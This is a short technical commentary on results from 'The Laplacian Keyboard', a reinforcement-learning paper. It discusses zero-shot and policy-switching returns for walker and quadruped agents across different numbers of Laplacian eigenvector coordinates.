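The very large percentages in the top row come from tasks where the zero-shot policy scored almost nothing, such as 3 points for running backwards. The walker's gains at 20 and 50 coordinates are better evidence that switching helps, because the zero-shot policy was already competent there.

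The quadruped did best with a single coordinate, even though adding an eigenvector cannot worsen the best fit to the reward. That coordinate tracks whether the body is upright, which all four quadruped tasks reward. *The Laplacian Keyboard* attributes the decline with more coordinates to the difficulty of learning more features and their policies. Zero-shot return therefore measures both the span and the quality of the learned policies, and either could cause a low return. Reporting the reward residual for each task alongside the return would help separate the two.

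Switching also made some results worse. On another data set, it lowered the quadruped's average by 41 per cent with 50 coordinates, even though the second policy could in principle have kept the zero-shot weights throughout. The paper attributes this mainly to the fixed interval between choices. On the data set in the table, switching with ten coordinates accumulated 1.3 to 2.9 times as much reward over the first 200,000 steps as an agent trained from scratch. That step count excludes the recorded data used to learn the embedding.
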